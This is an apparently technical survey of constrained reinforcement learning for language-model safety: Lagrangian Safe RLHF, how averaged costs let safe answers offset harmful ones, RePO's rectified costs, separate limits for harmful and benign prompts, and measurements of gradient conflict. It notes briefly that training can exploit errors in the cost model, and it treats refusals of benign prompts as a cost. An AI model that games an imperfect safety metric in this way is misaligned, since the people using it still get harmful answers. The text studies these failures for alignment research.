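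The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08 per cent of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, annotators judged 2.45 per cent of answers harmful and rated the final model as more helpful. However, each round used new preference data and newly trained reward and cost models, and the last two rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The improvement therefore reflects the whole procedure, and the multiplier's share of it is unknown.

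A separate test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight reaches the same trade-off as a constraint. The test included only two weights in the useful range, so a finer search might have matched the multiplier.

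### What differs from robot control

Responses are short and take little compute to generate, so a single batch can contain more than a hundred complete episodes. If response costs have a standard deviation of 10, the mean cost of 128 responses has a standard error of about 0.9. The dual update can then use recent data without the long averaging window that delays changes in λ in many robot experiments.

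The training objective also penalizes KL divergence from the starting model. Dai and colleagues add half of this penalty to the reward and half to the cost. After the division by 1 + λ, the KL penalty keeps a constant weight while the weight on reward shrinks, as happens with PPO's entropy bonus. The penalty adds curvature, which helps damp oscillation. But it can also make the cost limit impossible to meet, because even a very large λ can't remove the penalty for moving away from an unsafe starting model. The reward and cost gradients also no longer have to be parallel at the solution, as with SAC's entropy term.

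A third difference is that both scores come from networks that make mistakes. On pairs of test responses, the cost models in *Safe RLHF* agreed with the human harmlessness ranking only 74 to 76 per cent of the time. As with the robot's cost critic, training favours responses whose cost the network underestimates, so the measured cost can meet the limit while people still find the responses harmful.

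Finally, the conflict depends on the prompt. A good soup recipe is both helpful and harmless, but a complete weapon design is harmful because of what it helps the user do. As with the robot's states, averaging over both kinds of prompt can hide the conflict, so a designer should measure it separately for each kind.

### How an average can hide harmful answers

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for cases where very safe answers offset harmful ones. In its example, the answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

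The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Suppose 70 of 100 prompts are ordinary and get answers that each have a cost of −6, while the other 30 are dangerous and get answers that each have a cost of 10. The average cost is −1.2, so the dual update lowers λ and training puts more weight on helpfulness, even though 30 per cent of the answers are harmful.

A stricter limit doesn't reliably solve this. The model could bring the average down to −3 by refusing nine of the dangerous requests, at a cost of −10 each, or by lowering the cost of its ordinary answers from −6 to about −8.6 while still giving all 30 harmful ones. The Lagrangian favours whichever change loses less reward. In the robot tasks, a safe episode can offset only so much because an episode's cost can't fall below zero, but the cost model's scores have no such floor.

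Peng and colleagues observed this when they fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on a set of prompts where its average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not further improve safety. In their runs, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of Safe RLHF training.

### Penalising every harmful answer

Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost C with max(0, C). Safe answers then count as zero, so they can't offset dangerous ones. In the example with 100 prompts, the average rectified cost is 3, and the only way to lower it is to make the dangerous answers safer.

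RePO splits each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains on reward alone for the safe answers and on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) for the unsafe ones. All prompts share one λ, unlike methods that learn a multiplier for each state. λ can only rise, as with a robot whose cost limit is zero. Peng and colleagues cap it at 15 for Alpaca-7B. At their learning rate of 0.1, an average rectified cost of 3 would raise λ from 1 to the cap in 47 updates.

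The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models. The first three columns of results use the same reward and cost models as training, and the last uses GPT-4 as judge, mostly on other prompts.

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
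| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF's average cost was almost 7 below the limit of zero, yet the cost model still rated 23 per cent of its answers as unsafe. This is direct evidence that a model can meet the limit on average and still give many unsafe answers. The evidence that rectification caused RePO's advantage is weaker, because the baselines were trained with different settings. The Alpaca baseline was a model that Dai and colleagues had trained and released with their own settings, and on Llama, RePO's policy learning rate was 2.5 times the baseline's. RePO's training aims to make every answer safe but does not guarantee it, and some of its answers were still unsafe.

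Other methods tighten the average constraint. Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of meeting its limit, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic one. This addresses errors in estimating the average but still allows safe answers to offset harmful ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, and requires the trained model to be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. Very safe answers then can't make up for a larger share of harmful ones, but if 30 per cent of the reference model's answers are harmful, up to 30 per cent of the trained model's can be too.

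### Separate limits for harmful and benign prompts

Giving each kind of prompt its own limit can also prevent much of the offsetting. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) sets one limit on the rate of harmful help for harmful prompts and another on the rate of refusals for benign prompts. Each limit has its own multiplier, and both costs are probabilities between 0 and 1. Safe answers to benign prompts therefore can't offset harmful help, although a safe answer to one harmful prompt can still offset harmful help on another.

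The experiments used a two-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. It was trained with GRPO, a variant of PPO that replaces the critic with comparisons between several responses to the same prompt. Both limits were 10 per cent. Two faults kept the multipliers from working properly.

The first was a biased cost estimate. The scoring model's average refusal probability on benign prompts was 0.18, but the labelled rate was 0.02. With that bias, meeting the limit of 0.10 would have required a true refusal rate of −0.06. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the language model to refuse less, although its true refusal rate was already well within the limit. Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled responses.

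The second fault came from normalisation. For a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 − p, where p is the probability of harmful help, and subtracting the penalty λp gives 1 − (1 + λ)p. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group of responses, which is also proportional to 1 + λ. This factor cancels, so λ has no effect on that prompt's gradient. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) remedies this by normalising reward and cost separately before weighting them.

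| Training method | Harmful answers | Final multiplier on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | – |
| Corrected scores, joint normalisation | 10.2% | 3.2 to 4.7 |
| Raw scores, separate normalisation | 7.6% | 2.1 |
| Corrected scores, separate normalisation | 4.8% | 1.9 |

These are averages over three seeds on about 1,000 held-out prompts. The second row shows that a rising λ in a training log can be misleading, because it looks like growing pressure towards safety even when it does not affect the policy.

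Han also repeated the comparison with fixed weights, using another scoring model and one seed. The constrained run's λ peaked at 2 and then fell to 1.42, and 7.6 per cent of its answers were harmful. A fixed weight of 2 gave a statistically indistinguishable 8.1 per cent, but a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0 per cent, about the same as training with no limit. The final λ therefore does not reliably indicate the weight that a fixed penalty needs in a run of only 80 steps.

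In this design, reward and cost do not conflict on harmful prompts, because the reward rises as the model becomes less likely to give harmful help. Any conflict must come from the benign prompts, and would arise if learning to refuse harmful requests also made the model refuse harmless ones.

### How often the gradients conflict

Published measurements compare the gradient that should improve helpfulness with the one that should improve safety, so a negative cosine between them means conflict. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurement. It trained a four-billion-parameter model on general instructions for 100 steps and computed the full gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The average cosine was positive through most of training, so the two objectives were usually aligned.

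The experiments compared four ways of combining the gradients. Runs that added the two gradients recorded no conflicts, with or without projection to remove conflicting parts. Projection therefore never acted, and the small difference between the two methods' scores was due to chance. The full method uses projection and also balances the lengths of the gradients when they agree. Some conflicts occurred late in its training, and it projected 6.5 per cent of its updates on average. Removing the balancing lowered the helpfulness score by 0.38 and the harmlessness score by 0.19, while removing the projection lowered them by only 0.03 and 0.05.

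General instructions probably contain few requests where the objectives clash, so this result is weak evidence about training on dangerous prompts. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows how much the data matter. It measured the cosine between the gradient of a user's task and a safety gradient during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The cosine was 0.02 when the user's data contained no harmful examples, and it fell steadily to −0.16 as their share grew.

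Even −0.16 is a mild conflict for a Lagrangian step. It corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees between the reward and cost gradients, so the largest λ that improves both objectives is 39 times the smallest. If reinforcement learning gives similar angles, finding a λ in that range should be easy. However, the conflict could be stronger than measured because of noise.

Cosines also tend to be small in very large models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports values of about 0.006 over all parameters, even where a significant correlation existed. Two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.00003, so a value near zero can still be meaningful. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures conflict separately in each attention head, a small component of the network, because strong conflict in a few heads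 can be missed when all parameters are measured together.

### Oscillation, and projection against multipliers

Little data has been published on oscillation in this setting. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes optimistic steps to stabilise training, because developers deploy the last model, not an average of the models from training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, call Safe RLHF less stable than ordinary RLHF but don't measure the swings in λ or cost. Han's multiplier rose and then partly fell back, but 80 steps are too few to tell a single overshoot from a cycle. It is therefore still unknown whether multipliers oscillate as much in language models as in robot tasks.

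Direct comparisons between multipliers and gradient-based methods are also rare. Fang and colleagues include no multiplier among their baselines, but Li and colleagues compare their method, GAPO, with Safe RLHF on Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. GAPO rescales the gradients and computes their shortest weighted average, using only the network's last layer to save memory. When it scales two gradients to length 1, the shortest weighted average is always their plain average. This is a Lagrangian step with λ = |g_r|/|g_c|, the middle of the window on a logarithmic scale.

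On one set of test prompts, this version of GAPO raised the share of harmless answers from 69.2 to 83.8 per cent and the helpfulness score from 2.33 to 7.48. Safe RLHF reached a helpfulness score of 5.02 and left the share of harmless answers almost unchanged, at 68.4 per cent. This baseline may have been poorly tuned, because Dai and colleagues had cut harmful answers far more with Safe RLHF, though over three rounds and with new data. GAPO also has no cost limit and continues to optimise both scores, so a designer who needs a particular level of safety still has to check whether the final model reaches it.
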